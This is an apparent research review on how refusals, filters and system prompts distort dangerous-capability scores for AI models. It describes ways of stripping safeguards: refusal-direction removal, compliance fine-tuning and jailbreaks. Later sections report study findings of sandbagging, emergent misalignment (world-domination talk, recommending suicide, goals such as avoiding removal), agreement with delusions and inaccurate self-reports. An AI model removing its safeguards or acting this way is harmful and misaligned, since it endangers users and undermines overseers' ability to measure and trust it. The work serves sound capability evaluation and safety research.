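The edit does little damage to ordinary chat models. Arditi and colleagues reported results for the largest model in each of five families. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points, and scores on a set of school mathematics problems by at most 1.5. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, and refusal training probably affects how models answer them. Earlier researchers had seen the same drop when they used training to remove refusals.

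Wollschläger and colleagues measured a larger loss on TruthfulQA, 3.0 to 8.3 points across seven models, when they removed a direction found by averaging. The loss was 1.8 to 4.4 points when they removed their optimised direction, so a more careful edit can avoid part of the damage. General knowledge also changed little in newer models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models before and after the edit. Qwen3-32B fell the most, by 2.1 points, and the other five changed by less than one point.

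The edit did more damage to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried it on four open reasoning models. It increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. A model that scored 60% before the edit would score between 42% and 57% after it, which could put it below a capability threshold.

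These losses don't necessarily conflict with the small changes on MMLU. Both studies included Qwen3-8B, whose MMLU score rose slightly after the edit. But the model could use only four tokens (words or parts of words) for each MMLU answer, so the test could not have revealed damage to a long chain of reasoning.

Reasoning models may be harder to edit because whether they refuse can be determined at many points, while in an ordinary chat model it must be determined by the time the reply starts. To find out when this happens in reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. The answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the chain helped determine whether the model refused. Among prompts where the outcome depended strongly on the chain, the first sentence often determined whether a small model trained on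 the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 refused. In the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, the outcome was determined more gradually.

Many of today's strongest models reason this way, so the results from older chat models may be too optimistic for them. Testers who use the edit on a reasoning model should measure its losses on harmless tasks that require similarly long reasoning.

### Prompting a pre-trained model

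A tester with access to the pre-trained model can avoid post-training, and needs no further training to do so. The tester writes a prompt containing a few questions with full answers, then adds the test question and lets the model continue the pattern. The examples show the model what kind of text to produce, but they can't replace everything that instruction training adds. The raw GPT-4 that METR tested had a worked example in its prompt and still did far worse than the released version.

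Pre-trained models also refuse some harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three pre-trained models and to the chat models built from them. The pre-trained models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the pre-trained models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The rates depend on the prompt. Gemma 2 9B, for example, mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the format.

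One likely source of these refusals is the pre-training text. Web pages collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain some of its replies, including refusals. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pre-training data, and that Qwen2's developers had included instruction examples and text written by earlier models in theirs. A "pre-trained" model may therefore have had some of what people usually call post-training.

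This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 7B, which was trained mostly on text that predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones from the chat model built from it. One commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary writing often refuse harmful instructions, so a model that predicts what an "assistant" would say next will sometimes predict a refusal.

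The researchers then tested whether chat training creates a new refusal mechanism or strengthens an existing one. They took the refusal direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B and removed it from the pre-trained versions, which almost entirely stopped refusing. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. The edit didn't work on the pre-trained LLaMA 1, so its refusals may depend on something else. The test covered only three fairly small models, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is.

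Removing post-training doesn't reliably remove refusals, and it also removes the instruction training that makes the model's knowledge usable. Suppose a pre-trained model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test but refuses 48% of the questions. If the refusals are spread evenly, it will score (1 − 0.48) × 60%, or about 31%. A helpful-only branch could have the same problem, since it starts from the same pre-trained model. If its instruction training includes no harmful requests, that training won't directly teach it to answer them. The developer should measure how often the branch refuses, and may also have to train it to comply.

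One commenter on the post suggested that a jailbreak or a few examples in the prompt could get past refusals without training, and that training is instead useful for bringing out stronger capabilities. This is reasonable for short questions, but on long tasks, examples alone may leave much of the model's skill unused.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can use it | Refusals left | Cost to capability | Closeness to what an attacker would have |
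|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch without harmlessness training | The developer | Possibly those learned in pre-training | Probably small, though snapshots differ in skill | Close in behaviour to a fully jailbroken product; an attacker could get this exact version only by stealing it |
| Compliance training | Anyone with the weights, and some customers of fine-tuning services | Few on the subjects covered, possibly more elsewhere | Little or no loss of biology knowledge in the larger Llama 3 models | Very close if the weights are public or stolen |
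| Removing the refusal direction | Anyone with the weights | Varies; 13–31% with Joad and colleagues' mixed direction | Small in ordinary chat models, typically 5–30% in reasoning models | Very close if the weights are public or stolen |
| Prompting the pre-trained model | Anyone with the pre-trained weights | Often many; 48% of harmful requests in three models given no examples | Large on tasks with many steps | Possible if those weights are available, but a capable attacker would usually have better options |

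For a developer, the best version to test is usually a helpful-only branch, with compliance training added if the branch still refuses. An outside tester who has only the weights should generally prefer compliance training, particularly for a reasoning model. Removing the refusal direction takes fewer resources and works well as a quick check. An attacker with the weights can try several methods and keep whichever works best, so a tester who tries only one may underestimate what the attacker could achieve.

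Whichever version they use, testers should count refusals on the dangerous test itself, since a model that complies on one subject may refuse on another. They should also compare the altered model with the original on harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the altered model does 20% worse on the harmless tasks, its score on the dangerous test is probably too low.

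## How refusals, system prompts and filters change a score

Outside evaluators often have to test a model that still refuses some questions, and developers sometimes test the released version too. They can still learn something about the hidden capability by counting the refusals, which limit how much higher the score could have been. System prompts and filters are harder to account for because their effects don't always show up as refusals.

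### Putting limits on the hidden score

Suppose a test has n questions, and the model answers s correctly and refuses r. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the score is s/n. Let a be the accuracy the model would have had on the refused questions. If its results on the other questions stay the same, its score without refusals would be

(s + a × r) / n.

If a model answers s of n questions correctly and refuses r, its score depends on a, the share of refused questions it would have answered correctly. The tester doesn't know a, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting a to 0 gives the lowest possible score, s/n. Setting it to 1 gives the highest, (s + r)/n, which is the refusal-adjusted score. These limits differ by r/n, the share of questions the model refused, so a handful of refusals adds little uncertainty to the score.

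A tester who wants a single estimate can assume that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others. If the model refused r of the n questions and got s right, the estimated score for the whole test is s/(n − r), which is the same as dropping the refused questions and scoring the rest.

Models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which often concern specialised work that few people publish about. The model may know less about these subjects, especially if its developer filtered them out of the pre-training text. In that case s/(n − r), the share of answered questions it got right, overstates its capability. The same figure understates its capability if the model refuses easy questions because they name a notorious pathogen but answers harder ones with neutral wording. Testers can look for either problem by comparing how human experts did on the refused questions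 and on the rest. They can also ask the refused questions several more times, since a model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on another.

The upper limit can also be inaccurate. A cautious model may give a vague answer that a grader marks as wrong and the tester does not count as a refusal, so its score without refusal training could be higher than (s + r)/n. OpenAI reduces this problem by also counting "safe completions", replies that give only the harmless part of an answer. It finds refusals with probes, usually small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, so the upper limit depends on how accurate the probes are.

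### Astra's four biology tests

The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives both scores for each of the four tests OpenAI used for the High threshold in biology. All four test whether a model can help with practical laboratory work, which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions Astra refused, which makes it possible to calculate the estimate s/(n − r).

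| Test | Questions | Refusals marked wrong | Share refused | Estimate, s/(n − r) | Refusal-adjusted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 26.7% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 55.78% | 7.3% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 41.36% | 4.0% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
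| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 156 | 48.44% | 15.0% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra's refusals affect its pass or fail result only on the tacit knowledge test, which covers know-how that people rarely write down. Astra passed the virology and TroubleshootingBench thresholds even with its refusals marked wrong, and it would have missed the ProtocolQA threshold even if it had answered every refused question correctly.

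The tacit knowledge scores match 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. The 80% threshold requires 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right, or 62.5%. Each question has four choices, so guessing on the refused ones would be expected to add 4 correct answers and bring the score to 70%. Astra got 86.4% of the questions it answered right, so it probably has the skill to pass, unless the refused questions were much harder for it. With only 44 answered questions, though, the 95% margin of error on the 86.4% is about 10 points either way.

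The counts of 38 and 16 are inferred, because OpenAI doesn't state how many times it ran each test. The other three unadjusted scores don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. For example, 41.36% of 108 questions is 44.67, which would fit an average over three runs. Averaging doesn't affect the estimates in the table, which use only the percentages.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above three of the four thresholds and treated it as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment, it would have been above two. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because the strongest models may be scoring too close to the maximum to be distinguished from one another.

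The refusal-adjusted score is most inflated when a model refuses often and does badly on the questions it answers. Astra's adjusted score is 6.5 points above the estimate on TroubleshootingBench but only 3.6 points above it on the tacit knowledge test, even though Astra refused more of the tacit knowledge questions.

The same system card contains a second kind of adjustment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters off and reported "refusal-corrected" scores, which exclude refused questions. It obtained 57.8% on what appears to be the same virology test. The comparable OpenAI figure is 60.2%, which is calculated the same way, rather than 63.11%. Differences between the two versions of Astra, or in how the testers ran them, could explain the remaining gap of 2.4 percentage points.

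When models from different companies have similar scores, the way refusals are scored can also determine which looks stronger. Anthropic's best virology score for Opus 5 was 59%. Astra is behind Opus 5 if the tester counts refusals as wrong, slightly ahead if the tester drops them, and clearly ahead if the tester counts them as right.

### When more refusals look like more skill

Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier OpenAI models on some of these tests. OpenAI warns that some adjusted scores rose sharply as a result, and attributes the increases mostly to its safety training.

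The arithmetic explains why. Let q be the share of questions a model refuses and c its accuracy on the rest. Then

refusal-adjusted score = (1 − q) × c + q = c + q × (1 − c).

The adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, rises with the refusal rate even if accuracy on the answered questions stays the same. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions it attempts and refuses 5% of the test, its adjusted score is 62%. If its successor is equally skilled but refuses 25%, the adjusted score is 70%. When refusals are marked wrong, the score instead falls from 57% to 45%. A tester following only one of these scores would see either a gain of 8 percentage points or a loss of 12, even though the two models are equally skilled.

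Publishing scores both with and without an adjustment for refusals, as OpenAI does, helps readers tell whether a change comes from refusals or skill. If the adjusted score rises while the unadjusted one falls, the newer model is probably just refusing more. If both rise, it has probably become more skilled, and the change in the adjusted score, s/(n − r), gives a rough idea of how much.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, agrees that the few large gains are likely artefacts of the adjustment. Its writer lowered their estimate of Astra's capabilities after seeing the biology results, reasoning that a large general advance should have raised these scores more. OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold partly support this. Astra scored 0.528 at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble properly, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's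 previous leading model, scored 0.529. However, these are narrow prediction tasks and provide little evidence about Astra's progress outside biology.

### Testing a helpful-only version instead

For skills related to the Critical threshold, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse many requests, so it also tested a helpful-only version. The results were close, and neither version was consistently better:

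| Test | Standard Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Refusals therefore seem to have had little effect here. All three are proxy tasks in which the model predicts laboratory measurements, and the standard version had no obvious reason to refuse them. The helpful-only version's lower score on the protein task could be due to chance or to a small difference in skill between the versions. A version without refusals can do worse, so s/n is a lower limit only for the model the tester ran.

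The system card gives no helpful-only scores for the four High tests, where refusals were much more common. OpenAI could have run the 60 tacit knowledge questions on the helpful-only version to see whether it got enough of the refused ones right. A measured score would be more useful than a range from 63% to 90%, even though the two versions differ.

### The safety gap in open models

Outside researchers can make this comparison when a model's weights are public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the Llama 3 experiments, gives results for each model size. It defines the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance.

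Multiple-choice answers were scored by which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability of beginning its answer. This gives an answer even when the model would have refused, so refusals don't lower the accuracy figure. To measure compliance, each model was asked 283 openly dangerous biology questions, and another model judged whether it had complied. Refusals were then removed in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by removing the refusal direction from the weights.

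The accuracy column below is for the released models. Removing refusals changed it by no more than 0.01.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Compliance: released | Compliance: fine-tuned | Compliance: direction removed | Capability: released | Capability: fine-tuned | Capability: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
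| 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |

With fine-tuning, the gap grows from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. It dips to 0.49 at 70B because the released 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests, but the researchers still conclude that the gap widens with size. They couldn't make a good version of the 405B model with the refusal direction removed.

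Greater knowledge accounts for only part of this growth. With the refusal direction removed, estimated capability nearly doubled from the 1B model to the 8B model. Accuracy rose by about a third and compliance by nearly half, so much of the increase came from the removal working better on the larger model. Compliance was already near its maximum at 8B, so almost all of the increase from 8B to 70B came from greater knowledge.

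Accuracy on four-choice questions also overstates the ability of small models, since guessing gives 25%. Correcting for guessing would put the 1B model at about 0.43 and the 405B model at 0.80. The largest model's score would then be nearly twice the smallest's, compared with one and a half times without the correction.

The results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models show that testing only released models can be badly misleading. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests and had an accuracy of 0.51. The largest, with 72 billion, complied with 21% and had an accuracy of 0.84. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives scores of 0.38 for the smallest and 0.18 for the largest, so someone who tested only the released models would conclude that the largest was less than half as dangerous. But once the researchers had removed the largest model's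 refusals, its score rose to 0.82.

Post-training can produce a similar difference between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had almost identical accuracy, 0.83 and 0.82. Llama 3.1 complied with 39% of the requests and Llama 3.3 with 18%, so Llama 3.1's score with safeguards on was more than twice as high.

After training on 1,000 examples with safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, the 8B Llama model complied with 86% of the requests, up from almost none. Training on the 51 harmful examples raised compliance less. A company that customised such a model for ordinary work and then retested it could see its dangerous-capability score rise sharply even though the model had learned nothing dangerous.

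Fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering 100 harmless trivia questions. The quality score fell by 23 points for the 8B model and by 5 points for the 405B model, while removing the refusal direction changed it by at most 2 points. This loss did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, so the table may overstate how well the fine-tuned models answered the dangerous questions.

The product of accuracy and compliance is a rough measure. In a web summary of the study, Dombrowski and colleagues say they reworded multiple-choice questions to test compliance, but in the paper they say they had a model write new questions from a list of topics. If the paper's account is right, they measured accuracy and compliance on different sets of questions, and a model might know the answers in one set but not the other. They also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed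 to withstand fine-tuning.

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

A developer can make a model refuse more without changing its weights, by adding safety instructions to the system prompt. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful requests in seven languages, once with no system prompt and once with the one it uses on claude.ai, its consumer service. The filters were off both times. With the system prompt, the model gave harmful help on 1.46% of requests, compared with 3.66% without it. Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%.

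The same happened, by varying amounts, with the three other Claude models that Anthropic tested both ways. Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of the harmless requests on claude.ai, compared with 0.59% without the prompt. The prompt can make a bigger difference in long conversations. In simulated conversations about child safety, Opus 5 responded appropriately 86% of the time without the prompt and 99% with it.

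This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the system prompt, but Anthropic also varied whether the model could write out its reasoning first. Every run on claude.ai allowed this, while the results without a prompt average runs that allowed it and runs that did not. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning.

These are also tests of propensity, and Anthropic didn't publish a dangerous-capability test with and without the prompt. If capability questions resembled the harmless requests, the extra refusals would lower a score by less than half a point. Questions about acquiring a virus are probably closer to the harmful requests, where the effect could be much larger. Businesses that use the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) write their own system prompts, so a score with the claude.ai prompt would not apply to them.

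xAI relied heavily on the system prompt for Grok 4. It inserted a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, and reports that the model reasoned about the policy before deciding whether to refuse. With this in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, and at most 1% of them when testers used jailbreaks. According to xAI, the policy greatly reduced harmful answers, but it gives no rate without the policy, so nobody outside the company can work out how large the reduction was.

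xAI removed the safeguards for its tests of dangerous knowledge, yet the scores still depended on the product. On a text-only virology test, Grok 4 scored 0.60 through the API and 0.71 in the web version. On a test of laboratory procedures, the API version was slightly ahead, with 0.47 compared with 0.44. xAI doesn't explain these differences. They could come from tools or other instructions in the web product, so turning off safeguards does not guarantee that two set-ups will get the same score.

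### Filters and long tasks

Filters can affect a test in ways that don't show up in a count of refusals. In the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage cybersecurity filter for Opus 5, a probe screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Neither stage depends on whether the tested model would refuse.

The effect of triggering a filter depends on the product. When a safety check pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. An automated test using the API would therefore record a failure where a person using ChatGPT might finish the task.

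The effect builds up over long tasks. Suppose a filter has a probability p of stopping the model at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through k steps is

(1 − p)^k.

If a filter has a 1% chance of blocking each step, a model has a 90% chance of getting through a 10-step task without being blocked, but only a 37% chance for a 100-step task. A filter that rarely interrupts a short conversation could therefore hide most of a model's ability to carry out a long cyberattack. In practice the steps aren't independent, because some parts of an attack look much more suspicious than others.

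Refusals and filters can lower a model's score, which is a strong reason to turn filters off for cyber tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks, and gives credit for partial progress. Astra scored 100% "without production safeguards" and Sol scored 78.5%. The version of Astra that OpenAI first released refuses to write even a demonstration attack, so it would presumably score far lower, but OpenAI published no ExploitBench result for it.

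The phrase "production safeguards" could cover filters, trained refusals or both. OpenAI's system card describes refusals and monitoring as parts of the same set of protections, and doesn't specify which were off for ExploitBench. The scores therefore can't show how much capability each safeguard hides.

A perfect score with the safeguards off may also reflect more than skill. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. On a newer set of flaws, disclosed after its training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Sol's score was low partly because of a 300-turn limit, and it rose to 11.5% with fewer such limits. An ordinary test setting had therefore hidden about half of Sol's score, with no safeguard involved.

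The number of attempts also affects a score. OpenAI's comparison table lists Opus 5 at 70% on ExploitBench, which matches the figure in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic combined the progress from three attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI combined five for Astra. Extra attempts can only raise this kind of score, so the table probably overstates Astra's lead somewhat.

### When a weaker model answers

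Some products respond to a blocked request by passing it to a weaker model. The tester then receives an ordinary answer and may not notice that the model under test didn't write it. Let f be the share of questions passed on, c the stronger model's accuracy on the questions it keeps and w the weaker model's accuracy on the ones it receives. The product's score is

(1 − f) × c + f × w.

If the stronger model would score 80%, the weaker model would score 50%, and the product sends 30% of the questions to the weaker model, the product scores 71%. As that share approaches 100%, the product's score approaches the weaker model's. Fable 5 came close to this on cyber tasks, where it did about as well as Opus 4.8. Marking refusals as correct would not help, because the transcript may contain none. The tester needs a record of which model answered each question.

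OpenAI had to deal with this when it compared Astra with Anthropic's models, and the footnotes to its launch announcement describe three different solutions:

- On a test of professional health questions, it let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. The combination scored 58.1%, while Opus 5 alone scored 56.4%.
- It left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions.
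- On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, it listed scores from the Mythos models under the Fable names, because these have fewer safeguards.

Each choice is defensible, but the resulting scores measure different things. The health score measures a combination of two models. The ExploitGym score better reflects the underlying model's capability, but public users of Fable could not get that performance. A reader who looks only at the main table could easily take all of these figures as scores for the public product.

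A fallback model also affects tests of propensity. Anthropic ran its usual audit of Opus 5, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in thousands of simulated sessions and another scores the results. It then repeated the audit with the product's filters on, so Opus 4.8 took over whenever a filter triggered. Several scores got worse. The full product was more likely to help with prohibited cyberattacks than Opus 5 alone, though less likely than earlier releases.

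This is because Opus 4.8 is slightly more willing to help with such requests than Opus 5. Anthropic argues that passing requests to Opus 4.8 can still be safer, because it is much less capable of causing harm. The argument seems reasonable, but it depends on Opus 4.8 being weak enough at the particular task, which only a capability test can establish.

### Changing one layer at a time

The cleanest way to measure a layer's effect is to change only that layer. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited Llama-2 models with and without the system prompt, and the rate of harmful answers differed greatly. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ExploitBench once normally and once with a scaffold, software that prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. With the scaffold, the average number of steps completed rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16, a fairly small gain.

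The system cards for Astra, Opus 5 and Grok 4 don't report how one model's scores on the same set of dangerous-capability questions change as the developer switches the system prompt, the filters and the refusals on and off separately. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 come closest, but they measure how the system prompt and the filters affect the model's willingness to cause harm. The Llama and Qwen experiments isolate the effect of refusals in models that ran without filters.

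Removing safeguards one at a time can also understate how much they lower a score, because they overlap. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right, but its refusals and its filter both block the same 30, spread evenly over the easy and hard questions. With both safeguards on, the model scores 42. Turning off only the filter leaves the score at 42 because the model still refuses those questions, and removing only the refusals leaves it at 42 because the filter still blocks them. A tester who tried each change separately would conclude that neither safeguard lowered the score, but removing both would raise it to 60.

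If the two safeguards block different questions, the model scores 24 with both on, 42 with either one removed and 60 with both removed. To find out whether they block the same questions or different ones, a tester needs to run all four combinations, or eight if the system prompt is a third layer. Eight runs would cost little for a multiple-choice test but a lot for cyber tasks that take hours each, so a developer with a limited budget should start with the version that has every safeguard removed.

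## What else changes when refusals are removed

Testing capability on a helpful-only model relies on the assumption that it differs from the released model only in its refusals. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers from two fellowship programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined five existing models and found other problems in every one. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx 32B (a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) and a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusal direction removed.

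The researchers sent each model harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of safeguards, and then asked it about its answers. They repeated the requests with a system prompt telling the model to refuse. Other tests covered users with delusions, politically sensitive questions, deliberate failure at arithmetic, and harmful replies to harmless questions.

### Side effects in existing models

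Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only version of o3-mini also kept refusing in some domains, though it was often easier to jailbreak there than the original model.

Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret after complying, and disavowed harmful answers as inappropriate when the user asked about them. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. This suggests that their training had damaged their ability to refuse rather than making them follow any instruction.

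All the models except Sonnet 4.5 tended to support users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse can also teach it not to question absurd statements. However, in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), researchers made a model more sycophantic (more inclined to please the user) with little change in how often it refused harmful requests. A tester therefore can't infer how sycophantic a model is from how often it refuses, or the reverse.

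To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave each model simple arithmetic problems and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in its system prompt. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions, or less.

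The Qwen models had a further problem, because Alibaba trains them not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. One of the researchers gave figures in the discussion below the post. With reasoning on, the unedited Qwen3.5 refused 21% of these questions and followed the party line on 72.5%, leaving 6.5% with an uncensored answer. The edited copy refused none but followed the party line on 96.5%, so removing the refusals increased propaganda without increasing uncensored answers.

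### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects. In the experiment that gave it its name, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Jinx was clearly misaligned when asked eight harmless questions from that experiment. It suggested crimes, said it wanted world domination and sometimes invented system instructions to "ignore human laws and values". Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and in these it usually said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The edited Qwen3.5 was also somewhat misaligned.

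OpenAI found a narrower version of the problem in a helpful-only GPT-4o, which it built by filtering refusals out of the post-training data and then rewarding the model for answering every request. Wang and colleagues judged 7% of the model's answers to 44 test questions to be misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. Further training on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at coding tests, raised the rate to as much as three times the original, mostly by producing more answers of the same kinds.

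Several papers from 2026 question how robust emergent misalignment is. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers using different judge models and different treatments of scores on the cut-off, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on odd but harmless text, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. The 7% rate for helpful-only GPT-4o is not far above that, but OpenAI used different questions and a stricter grader, and the answers it describes are plainly harmful.

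The effect also depends heavily on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that a model's answers were worse on questions that resembled its training data, and they reject the popular explanation that the model has taken on an evil persona. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a single 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 good examples. The rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the good answers about as short as the bad ones.

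Models differ widely too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured the change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, although the training method may have had less effect on Qwen. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions used for Jinx, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

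All four groups still produced the effect, and Jinx's answers are too extreme for the choice of judge to explain. But most of the groups' experiments used bad advice, insecure code or odd text rather than compliance with harmful requests. The misalignment rate measured in one helpful-only model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

### Shallow training as a likely cause

The helpful-only study's explanation is shallow anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests but leaves much of its earlier character in place. The regret fits this explanation, since a model that returns to its old values when questioned has probably not learned new ones.

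To test the idea, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on compliant answers to harmful requests, then rewarded them for complying. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general skills. The resulting models had many of the same faults, such as expressing regret, agreeing with delusions and disregarding a system prompt that asked them to refuse. Misalignment generally rose as training went on. In Haiku it was mostly subtle, and often took the form of saying it wanted greater capabilities.

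As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data. The models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the results. The control covered only the first stage of training, which used example answers, and not the later stage, which used rewards.

The experiments show that simple compliance training can cause these problems, but not that it did so in the existing models, because the developers haven't published how they made those models. Compliance training can't explain the problems in the edited Qwen3.5 if the only change to that model was the removal of its refusal direction. One commenter on the post suggested that the direction overlaps with other behaviour, so removing it disturbs that behaviour too. Another had spent a week on similar experiments and found that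 removing the direction left a model's other tendencies largely intact. They also reported that training on eager or obedient answers caused far more misalignment than training on plain ones. If this result holds, testers could reduce the side effects by training on plain answers.

Compliance training often caused more misalignment when the researchers started with a pre-trained model than when they started with a finished chat model. This is a drawback for any helpful-only branch that needs compliance training.

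### Training a helpful-only character

If shallow training is the cause, teaching the model a complete character should help. The researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave. It covered behavior that compliance training leaves out, such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals and answering sensitive political questions objectively.

They trained the models in up to three stages:

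1. They added conversations about the constitution to the compliance answers and mathematics problems.
2. In the fuller version, they also trained the model on synthetic documents, machine-written texts based on the constitution.
3. They rewarded answers that a judge model found consistent with the constitution. The judge saw only the answers, not the reasoning behind them.

Both versions complied with harmful requests about as readily as before. They were less misaligned, rarely expressed regret, and were more likely to refuse when the system prompt told them to. The Qwen models also gave fewer censored answers. The researchers checked whether the training had merely hidden the misalignment by sending some harmful requests before asking questions designed to reveal a desire for power. The models trained on documents became slightly more misaligned, but remained much less so than other helpful-only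 models.

Agreement with delusions was harder to fix and often persisted despite training meant to reduce it. The models were also more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first. When asked how their developers had trained them, they often said they had been trained to be harmless as well as helpful.

Models trained on documents also sandbagged more, underperforming at arithmetic significantly more often than ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Some did so even when the system prompt gave them no goal, after inventing one such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge. A more coherent character isn't necessarily better for a capability test. The version trained without documents may be the safer choice, since it kept many of the improvements without the same rise in sandbagging.

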